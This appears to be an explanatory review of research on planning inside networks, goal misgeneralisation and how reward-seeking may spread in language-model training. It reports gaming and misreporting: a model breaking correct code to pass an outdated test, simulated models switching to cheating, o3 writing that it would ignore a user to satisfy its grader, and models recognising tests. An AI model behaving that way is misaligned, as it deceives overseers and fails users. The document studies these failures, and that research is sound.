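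*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, explains much of how the network builds a plan. The network stores grids of numbers, called channels, matching the board's layout. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network first marks a few squares beside the boxes and targets. It then extends these marks a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they join up. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes lead from the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

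The researchers tested this account by erasing what the channels stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that held routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level. In 2024 they had found little evidence that the network compared alternative plans, but in the later study they found how one route suppresses another, so a probe's failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there.

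### Planning a rhyme

Language models are much larger than the Sokoban network, and researchers understand far less of what happens inside them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, writes rhyming couplets. The researchers built a simplified copy of part of the model from units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features suggest which concepts the model is using, and researchers can suppress or strengthen those features in the original model.

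In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it" and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model changed the rhyme and chose different words to lead up to it. Similar edits at other positions had no effect on the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

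This shows that the model sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model had improvised the other poems or their method had missed its plans.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that parallel those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But many models that encode a coming rhyme don't seem to use that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. When the researchers altered the activations, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to depend on the encoded rhyme.

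*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition of planning within one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next piece of text. Under this definition, the same internal representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this definition in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" led them to write "an" instead of "a" before it. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones rarely planned far ahead. These results don't limit how far ahead a model can plan when it writes out its reasoning, because it can then read the plan back from its own text.

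### Why some agents must contain a model of their environment

Probes and interventions examine one network at a time, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for a whole class of agents. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained.

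The agent in the theorem receives a goal, such as "go to the workshop, then pick up the tool, then return". A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

The environment's behaviour consists of the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. The theorem says that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each of these from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than:

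|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000. The observer's estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times. Before it starts, it must commit to aiming for the door to open either at most three times or more than three times. A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. An observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing "three" to other numbers and seeing where the robot switches goals. The robot couldn't keep making good choices unless its policy contained that information.

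The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see its full state, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

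Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent only has to bring about outcomes with its next action, an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent can pick the best action without any information about how likely that action is to work. This is a reason to expect more internal structure in agents that pursue goals over many steps than in systems that solve isolated one-step problems.

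Real agents don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so the researchers tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's reliability assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

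The theorem concerns information that an observer can recover from an agent's policy. Its authors stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and a successful probe has the same limitation. The theorem also doesn't suggest that the agent has a goal of its own. The agent competently pursues whatever goal it is given, much like the system in Christiano's example that works towards Y as readily as X. An agent could therefore have an accurate model of its environment and plan well even if all its goals came from prompts.

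### Looking for the goal itself

The Sokoban player comes closest to having a lasting goal among the networks in these studies. It traces routes back from the targets in every level without a prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

The network's goal also differs slightly from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the numbers in the route channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the marks along it join up sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network can only play Sokoban, however, and carrying a goal from one level to the next is a much narrower ability than carrying one from a software budget to a hospital's waiting lists.

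Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for signs of goal-directedness in general, without naming a particular goal. One version of their measure compares two ways of producing a policy π. Some policies do well on sparse rewards, which depend on only a few outcomes and so favour looking many steps ahead. Others do well on dense rewards, which are spread over many outcomes. The measure is how much more likely π is to come from the sparse group:

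G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | dense)

If both groups are equally common, this equals p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a policy like π came from the sparse group. A classifier can learn to estimate p.

To try a version of this on language models, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an early open model from Meta, on a set of maths problems. For some copies, the training process scored only one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text. For others, it scored every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations. When tested on copies trained on a different set of maths problems, it ranked them in the expected order, with one-token training as the most "sparse", ten-token training next and full training last.

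Rajcic and Søgaard object that a probe of this kind depends on its makers' idea of a goal. Nobody has an exact criterion for which systems are goal-directed, so the makers choose examples and hope that the probe learns what the examples have in common. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the right answers are hard to establish. The objection is strong in this case, because scoring one random token in a maths text doesn't obviously give a model any distant outcome to aim for. The classifier may simply have learned to recognise the traces of sparse training. If so, its success on new problems shows that these traces are consistent, but not that they relate to goals.

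This objection applies less to the Sokoban probes. Researchers chose those labels too, but the labels were physical events, such as a box moving left, and the interventions showed that the network used the information the probes detected.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that different networks may pursue the same goal in completely different ways, leaving no common sign for a probe to detect. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is a good reason for caution when applying a probe trained on one network to another. But these networks only classified data points and did not act in an environment, and the probes used their weights instead of their activations during a task. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main planning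 mechanisms in four other Sokoban networks trained independently, so networks of the same design sometimes learn similar solutions.

Another of their objections is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and a probe that found "yellow" inside it would not show that the mouse's searches lead to cheese. Internal and behavioural evidence can support each other in this case. If a probe and an intervention suggest that the mouse is looking for yellow, an experimenter can offer it a yellow ball and some white cheese and see which it approaches.

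These studies barely address whether language models have lasting goals. GPT-OSS-20B was given its goal square in the prompt, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhyme affected only one line. The attraction to useless keys is more promising to study, because the model may have acquired it in training. Researchers could try to find the activations that draw the model towards keys, suppress them and see whether the detours stop. They could then make the same edit in a text adventure or a puzzle with a different prompt. If that edit removed the attraction in every setting, the model would have an internal state that produces the same preference across settings. If each setting needed a different edit, the attraction would be better explained as a collection of separate habits.

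## How does training make goal pursuit carry over to new kinds of task?

An agent's skill may carry over to a new environment without its goal. Two experiments from 2021 with game-playing agents show the difference.

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a huge collection of simulated 3D worlds and games (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). The final agent trained on about 700,000 games. Its input in each game included a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. It earned a reward for every moment the goal was met, but it could not see the reward, so it had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded.

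This agent earned some reward in every new test game that a person could have played, including hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had met in training. A single moment of reward was enough to count as taking part in a game. In one test, the researchers put the agent's target on a raised floor with no ramp, a layout absent from its training worlds. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers note that the agent may just have had a general habit of throwing objects when stuck. The test worlds also had the same controls and physics as the training worlds.

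### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simpler game where the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents' skill at dodging and jumping carried over to the new levels, but they generally ignored the coin, which was the intended goal, and ran to the end of the level.

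Langosco and colleagues separated this goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents, whose behaviour is better predicted by a goal, and devices, whose behaviour is better predicted by a fixed rule. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in a new environment but still behaves more like an agent than a device. In a small grid, the probability of being an agent was 99.99% for a policy that headed for the target's old location and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point changed.

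Counting coins would have shown the problem less clearly, because an agent heading for the end of a level often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, reported that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent could have got more coins because it was better at dodging hazards.

"Run to the end" was also only a guess at the goal, since the agents might have been heading for the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin in the same agent.

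In XLand, the same room could come with many different goals, so an agent that ignored its stated goal would have scored badly. In CoinRun, the layout varied but the coin was always at the end, so an agent could ignore the coin without scoring any worse. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

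These fixes require someone to notice which two goals training fails to distinguish. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more automatic approach, in which a program looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly where the two goals conflict, so the program tends to pick those levels. The approach reduced the problem, but it relies on the program being able to generate such levels.

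### When a second goal follows the first

Developers usually train language models in several stages, so a goal from one stage might survive the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 small agents in mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned to reach one kind and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

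The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required them to. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, the agents also still somewhat favoured features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them.

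A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises the target's value to 4, dividing any increase equally between the two features. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. The agent then trains on a red diamond, which is already worth 2 because it is red. Training adds only the remaining 2, so red rises to 3 and diamond to 1. If the agent had trained only on the red diamond, diamond would have reached 2. The red cross is now worth 5 and the red diamond 4, so the agent would still prefer its old target if it met both.

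In the full model, agents can learn more about some features than others. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The features that carry over therefore seem to depend on details of the network and the images, and nobody can yet predict them from the reward. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent once, and it is unknown how far their results apply to language models.

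### From office work to software

In all these games, the new tasks looked much like the old ones. Ritchie and colleagues tried a bigger change in subject matter with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight language model. They trained it on 363 office tasks, which involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and planning, but no software engineering. A program scored each task by checking the final files and services against a list of criteria.

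In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful runs on these tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. Before this stage, the model being trained completed too little of most tasks for reinforcement learning to start. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempted each task eight times and earned a reward for each attempt equal to the share of criteria met.

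The trained model's success rate on 40 office tasks kept out of training rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that use many tools, it rose from 22.2% to 31.8%. The most surprising gain, from 20.5% to 26.3%, was on SWE-Bench Pro, where models have to fix problems in real software repositories.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the two versions of the model on 103 tasks that only the trained version solved. Of these, 77 came from SWE-Bench Pro, 14 from Toolathlon and 12 from the office tasks. The researchers used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to look for the earliest point where each failed run went wrong, and checked its reports against the records. They found improvements in all four abilities they think an agent needs to run a goal loop.

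In one task, the models had to calculate how often homepage clicks led to store visits. The original model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, remarked that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a software task, the original model wrote a parser that correctly preserved line breaks, then broke it to pass an outdated test. The trained model followed the task's requirements. In another software task, the original model replaced some old functions and checked that the new ones were in place, but never looked for other code that still used the old ones. The trained model found that code and updated it.

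The researchers also measured behaviour across 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whether or not the model solved them:

| Behaviour | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per run that only look something up | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text already seen in that run | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines added to the code | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Runs that include a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
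| Runs in which an edit follows a passed test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

The trained model looked things up slightly less often and wrote far less code, so extra effort alone can't explain these figures. The increase in testing is the best evidence that a habit carried over. Office tasks don't require software tests, so the model seems to have learned to check its work and then used what it already knew about how programmers do that.

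But the habit may have come from Kimi K2.6, which probably learned to check its work partly by writing software. Ritchie and colleagues compared only the original model with the fully trained one, so their results can't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. If imitation caused most of the change, the results would show that a model can pick up another model's working habits from office examples, which is different from learning them by pursuing goals.

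The case studies also leave out the tasks that only the original model solved. A gain of 5.8 percentage points on 731 tasks is a net gain of about 42 tasks. If the trained model newly solved 77, it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved, which is nearly a quarter of the original's successes. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since each version had one attempt per task, but they could also mean that more checking or smaller edits sometimes do harm. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. A success rate of 27.5% on 40 office tasks means 11 successes, but the researchers list 12 newly solved tasks, so the case studies may have used different runs.

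These results come from one model and one training run. Ritchie and colleagues didn't vary the features of the office tasks, so they don't know which ones mattered, or whether the same amount of software training would have helped more. They also work at Surge AI, which supplies training data and would benefit if long office tasks turned out to be widely useful. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is good evidence that something useful carried over, but the explanation in terms of goals is much less certain, as the researchers acknowledge.

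### Training that makes other tasks harder

Training in a single environment does not usually produce gains like these. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, in one of four text environments (an online shop, household chores, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and tested it in the other three. In the experiments that covered all four, the model always improved where it trained and got worse everywhere else. Training on household chores raised its success rate there by 60.6 percentage points but lowered its success rate in the laboratory from 18.0% to 10.0%, even though the two environments call for similar actions.

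Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, damaged the model's other abilities less than training on household chores did, even though chores are closer to the real world. Sokoban and the laboratory did the least damage overall, and both had long descriptions to read and needed many steps. With only four environments, this could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested one of the two features directly. They added irrelevant details to what the model read, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a shopping page. Combined success in the other environments was 6% to 43% higher than after training without these details, but usually still lower than before training. The researchers didn't test whether longer plans help in the same way.

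Imitation training before reinforcement learning protected abilities in the environments it covered but made abilities in other environments easier to lose. For example, reinforcement learning in the shop environment barely changed success at Sokoban in a model without the imitation stage, but cut it by 36% in a model whose imitation stage had left out Sokoban.

The results might differ from those of the office experiment because of the model's size or the variety of its training. Ritchie and colleagues used a model about fifteen times as large and tasks in 27 categories, many of which combined several tools. A trick that works in one online shop is of little use across so many kinds of task. But no experiment has yet varied size and variety separately.

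### Longer training tasks

Two studies from October 2026 trained models on long tasks in a terminal, where an agent types commands and reads the results. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, used only imitation. They built 1,535 tasks from professional work in 25 fields and had another model attempt them. If a task's files already did part of the work, they rebuilt the task so that the agent had to do it. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 runs by a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The runs averaged about 53 turns.

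The trained model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. It also improved at some quite different work. Its success rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which tests business automation, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, which tests services such as deliveries and travel. Gains on two customer-service tests were smaller, at 5.5 and 2.6 percentage points. The training transferred more widely than in Ritchie and colleagues' study, but again the model was copying a more capable one. Zou and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on short runs by the same teacher, so the gains may not be due to the length of the runs.

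*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead, which has a particular problem with long tasks. The paper's training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. When each of G attempts has a chance p of success, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, which is 66% for eight attempts with a 5% chance each.

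Hu and colleagues therefore rewarded progress. They generated a complete, correct solution first, such as a finished sales database, then damaged the files and asked the agent to restore them. Because they knew every correct intermediate state, a program could score how much of the work was done. The reward for an attempt was:

R = 1[success] + 0.25 Φ

The first term is 1 if the agent submits a fully correct result and 0 otherwise. Φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how complete the work is at the end. A complete success always earns more than any failure, but a failed attempt now earns more if more of the work is complete. In a trial with a small model, the average test score started at 0.25. It stayed there when only complete success was rewarded, and rose to 0.29 when progress was rewarded.

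With 1,170 such tasks, the method raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 76.4% to 79.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the 18 computing and maths tasks in the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, the rate rose from 4% to 10%, a gain of about one task. The training tasks were also mostly about computing and maths, so these results provide little evidence of whether the gains transfer to other kinds of work.

The same training raised a larger model's success rate on those 18 tasks from 29% to 37% of attempts, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do. This could be because it became better at keeping to its goal, or because it made fewer mistakes in using the terminal.

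### Goal pursuit, persistence or better tool use?

Ritchie and colleagues list persistence, exploration, instruction following and tool use as other possible explanations for part of their gain. Better tool use is especially hard to exclude because small improvements at each step add up over a long task. The office-trained model did get better at single operations, gaining 3.5 percentage points on a function-calling benchmark, so better tool use probably explains some of its improvement on long tasks.

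Researchers could apply Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness before and after training to help separate better tool use from greater goal-directedness. If the model's performance on a whole job improved only as much as its results on the parts predict, better tool use would be enough to explain the gain. If performance improved more than that, the model would be making fuller use of its abilities.

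Zou and colleagues gave their original and trained models 12 hours to combine several views of a scene into one 3D model. The original model stopped after 12.1 minutes because it had scored well on a measure it had designed itself. The trained model kept going, and its final score was 27% higher. It also discovered that comparing its result with a single view missed surfaces visible only from elsewhere, so it did more than repeat the same work for longer. This is only one example, though, and the researchers chose it. To control for persistence, a fairer comparison would send the original model back to work each time it stopped, until both models had used the same amount of time. If the original model caught up, training would mainly have taught the other model to keep working.

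A change of instructions would distinguish goal pursuit from persistence more clearly. Suppose a model is halfway through cutting a software budget when its user says the budget no longer matters and the team needs the most reliable tools. A merely persistent model would keep looking for savings, whereas one that had learned to organise its work around a goal would stop making cuts and revisit contracts it had already decided to cancel.

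Researchers could test whether long tasks teach a model to pursue goals in new kinds of task by training two copies of it on the same office material. One copy would do whole jobs, and the other would do the same steps as separate problems. If the first copy then did better on software tasks, that would suggest it had learned something from connecting the steps that it had not learned from practice with the tools. The goals in those tasks would still come from prompts, though. To find a preference that came from training itself, researchers would need a test more like Brown and Young's mazes, where the agent has to choose between two outcomes and its instructions favour neither.

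## Can training give a model one goal that it pursues in many environments?

The best-studied candidate for such a preference is reward itself. Developers train a language model on a huge variety of tasks with different targets, but in every task a grader (the process that scores the model's output) decides the reward. A model could therefore learn one goal that covers all of them, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader might be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after release.

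Reward-seeking would be unusually hard to train away. CoinRun agents became much more likely to pursue the coin once trainers moved it around, because running to the end no longer earned the same reward. Varying the tasks doesn't separate reward-seeking from the intended goal in this way. A reward-seeker that understands the grader will do whatever is rewarded, so it behaves differently from a model with the intended goal only where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. In those cases, training favours the reward-seeker.

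### High reward without a goal of reward

A model can earn reward without thinking about it. *Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, describes the extreme case of a model that has memorised a good action for every situation in training. It would score perfectly, although nothing inside it represents reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a more realistic example of an AI that picks up rubbish. The AI might contain a rule such as "if something that looks like rubbish is near the centre of view, grab it". Training strengthens the rule because following it earns reward, but the rule refers only to rubbish.

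Betley uses "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI that influences what it does. Reward-seeking is one such pattern, and it competes with many others that can also produce high scores. Geodesic, a research group, built a small mathematical model of this competition. In one step of basic policy-gradient training, the change in a pattern's score is proportional to:

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

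Here π(a) is how often the model uses pattern a, r(a) is the reward the pattern earns on average, and r̄ is the average reward over all patterns. A higher score makes the model use the pattern more. A pattern therefore spreads if it earns more reward than average, and it spreads faster if it is already common.

Suppose two motives, such as wanting to help the user and wanting a high score, lead to exactly the same actions in training. They earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start becomes even more common. Geodesic simulated an aligned and a misaligned motive that led to success equally often in training but to different actions elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixes of the two had identical success rates throughout training. In a new setting, only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well.

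Starting with little cheating gives less protection when cheating earns more than honesty. In another simulation, honest attempts at a task earned 0.8 on average because some cases were too hard, while cheating always earned 1. If cheating was rare at first, the simulated model learned to do the task honestly, but with enough more training it switched to cheating. Geodesic's model covers only one task, so it can't explain why a goal might spread across many.

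### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* takes up that question with a toy model of its own. In each environment, it divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward is then:

E[R] = p s + (1 − p) l

The number p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill, s, is the average reward when it does, and the local skill, l, is the average reward when it doesn't. The local skill comes from habits that suit one environment and may be useless in another. If a model thinks about its grader in one attempt in a thousand, and earns an average of 0.7 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't, its expected reward is 0.001 × 0.7 + 0.999 × 0.4, or about 0.4003.

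Training can raise the expected reward by improving either skill or by changing p, how often the model seeks reward. Raising p helps only while the reward-seeking skill, s, is greater than the local skill, l, which the essay calls a positive skill gap. But each skill improves in proportion to how much the model uses it, and at the start the model almost always uses the local skill. In a single environment, the local skill may therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking can still become dominant if the local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill starts out lower but improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

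Training a model in many environments can shift the balance towards reward-seeking because of transfer, the extent to which a change from training in one environment also appears in another. Asking "what will they check?" could be as useful for a spreadsheet as for a computer program, whereas a trick for searching one online shop is useful only there. If so, training in each environment makes reward-seeking more common in all the others, while the model has to learn each local skill separately. The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training.

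As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose reward-seeking begins in one attempt in 1,000. Geodesic's formula implies that, while reward-seeking is rare and its advantage is steady, the average number of attempts per instance of reward-seeking falls by roughly the same amount in each round of training. Suppose training in one environment lowers that number by 20 before the local skill catches up, so that reward-seeking rises to one attempt in 980 and stays there. If reward-seeking transfers completely between environments and local skills don't transfer at all, training in ten environments raises it to one in 800, and training in about 50 lets it take over. If it had begun in one attempt in 10,000, it would have needed about 500 environments.

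The simulations in *Physics of RL* gave the same kind of result. The rarer reward-seeking was at first, the more environments it needed, and the boundary was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. This held when the environments differed and transfer between them depended on how similar they were.

The essay acknowledges that its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. It also assumes that what a model learns about a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help when it does think about the grader. This second assumption is unrealistic, but correcting it would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, because reward-seeking attempts could also use the local skills.

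A reader raised a better objection: reasoning about reward takes extra computation. If it works only by drawing on skills that the model has already learned for each task, there is little reason to expect training to add it. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, and it isn't reward-seeking. The toy model gives a reason to expect varied training to favour general strategies over local ones, but it doesn't show that the general strategy must concern reward. "Do what the instructions ask" might spread in the same way, as Ngo and colleagues suggested. According to the essay itself, the same mathematics would apply to seeking power if that increased reward in enough environments.

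In December 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a more formal treatment, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Teun van der Weij and colleagues there worked on it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, uses measurable quantities to describe the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The paper's toy model suggests this happens because each added environment leaves less training for the others, so skills specific to one environment improve more slowly, while a strategy that transfers still benefits from all the training.

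The researchers tested the decomposition on several reinforcement learning set-ups and found that it held, so it is a better foundation than the toy model, which consisted only of equations and simulations. But accurately explaining why a trait spread in one training run doesn't tell us how common reward-seeking will be in a new one. That depends on how often the model sought reward to begin with, how much it gained by doing so, and how well the habit transferred. Researchers would have to measure all three in the new run.

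### Signs that models think about their graders

There is direct evidence that some models have learned to pursue the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. A user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model wrote that it would disregard the request to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but on tests designed to bring out the behaviour, two versions of the model reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of runs and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

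Such actions appeared in more runs than such reasoning did, so what a model writes is an incomplete guide to what it is doing. Evidence from models' activations supports this. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easy from those where it was harder, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to counteract the model's representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

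That last result suggests that the representation helped the model score well. It doesn't show how the model would act if its grader rewarded one thing and its developers wanted another.

### Teaching a model what its grader prefers

Højmark and colleagues designed their experiments to create that conflict. They taught two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. The copies should behave alike if the model ignores its grader, whereas if it seeks reward, each should do what it believes will score well.

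The researchers gave the model these beliefs through further training, because a capable model might not accept beliefs stated in a prompt, or might recognise a test and act as it thought the testers wanted. When they told GPT-5.5 that its grader and its users preferred different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote what the users wanted. For the training, they had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. They then trained each copy to predict those documents, much as a language model first learns facts from the internet.

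The documents covered only what people and graders preferred, not how AI models responded. If they had included models' responses, a model might have imitated them, and the researchers would have learned nothing about its goals.

Most of the experiments used choices of programming style with no right answer: whether to build a Python list with an ordinary loop or a more compact list comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors smoothly or stop at once. A model has little reason of its own to favour one option over the other.

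Early attempts failed because a model's beliefs about one party affected its beliefs about another. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law required list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only that its grader liked comprehensions might use them because it inferred that users liked them too.

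To exclude this explanation, the researchers gave every preference an opponent. One copy learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and the other learned the reverse. Each side supplied about 4,600 documents, with the amounts of text matched. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is:

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

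A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. When the researchers combined results from different tests, they compared log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), instead of the shares themselves, because if a model already uses a style 98% of the time, that share can rise by only two percentage points, however strongly the model responds.

They then checked whether the method could find a preference they had planted. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the model from the maze study: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in favour of the grader over users.

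On three other sets of coding tasks, the method again identified the copies that favoured the grader and the leadership. But the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on all three. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader, since the measure showed that the copy had moved towards users. This explanation is plausible, but it means that comparisons between versions of a model are more reliable than the size of a single gap.

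### What changed as o3 trained

For the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve o3's abilities. None had received safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, the leadership and EU law) and two ways of assigning the preferences. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved an ethical problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

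Averaged over the 14 sets, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever party the grader was competing with. When two other parties competed, such as users and the leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little. This comparison is the best feature of the experiment, because those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents or more responsive to any party's preferences. The researchers also tested several other explanations, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, but none accounted for the result.

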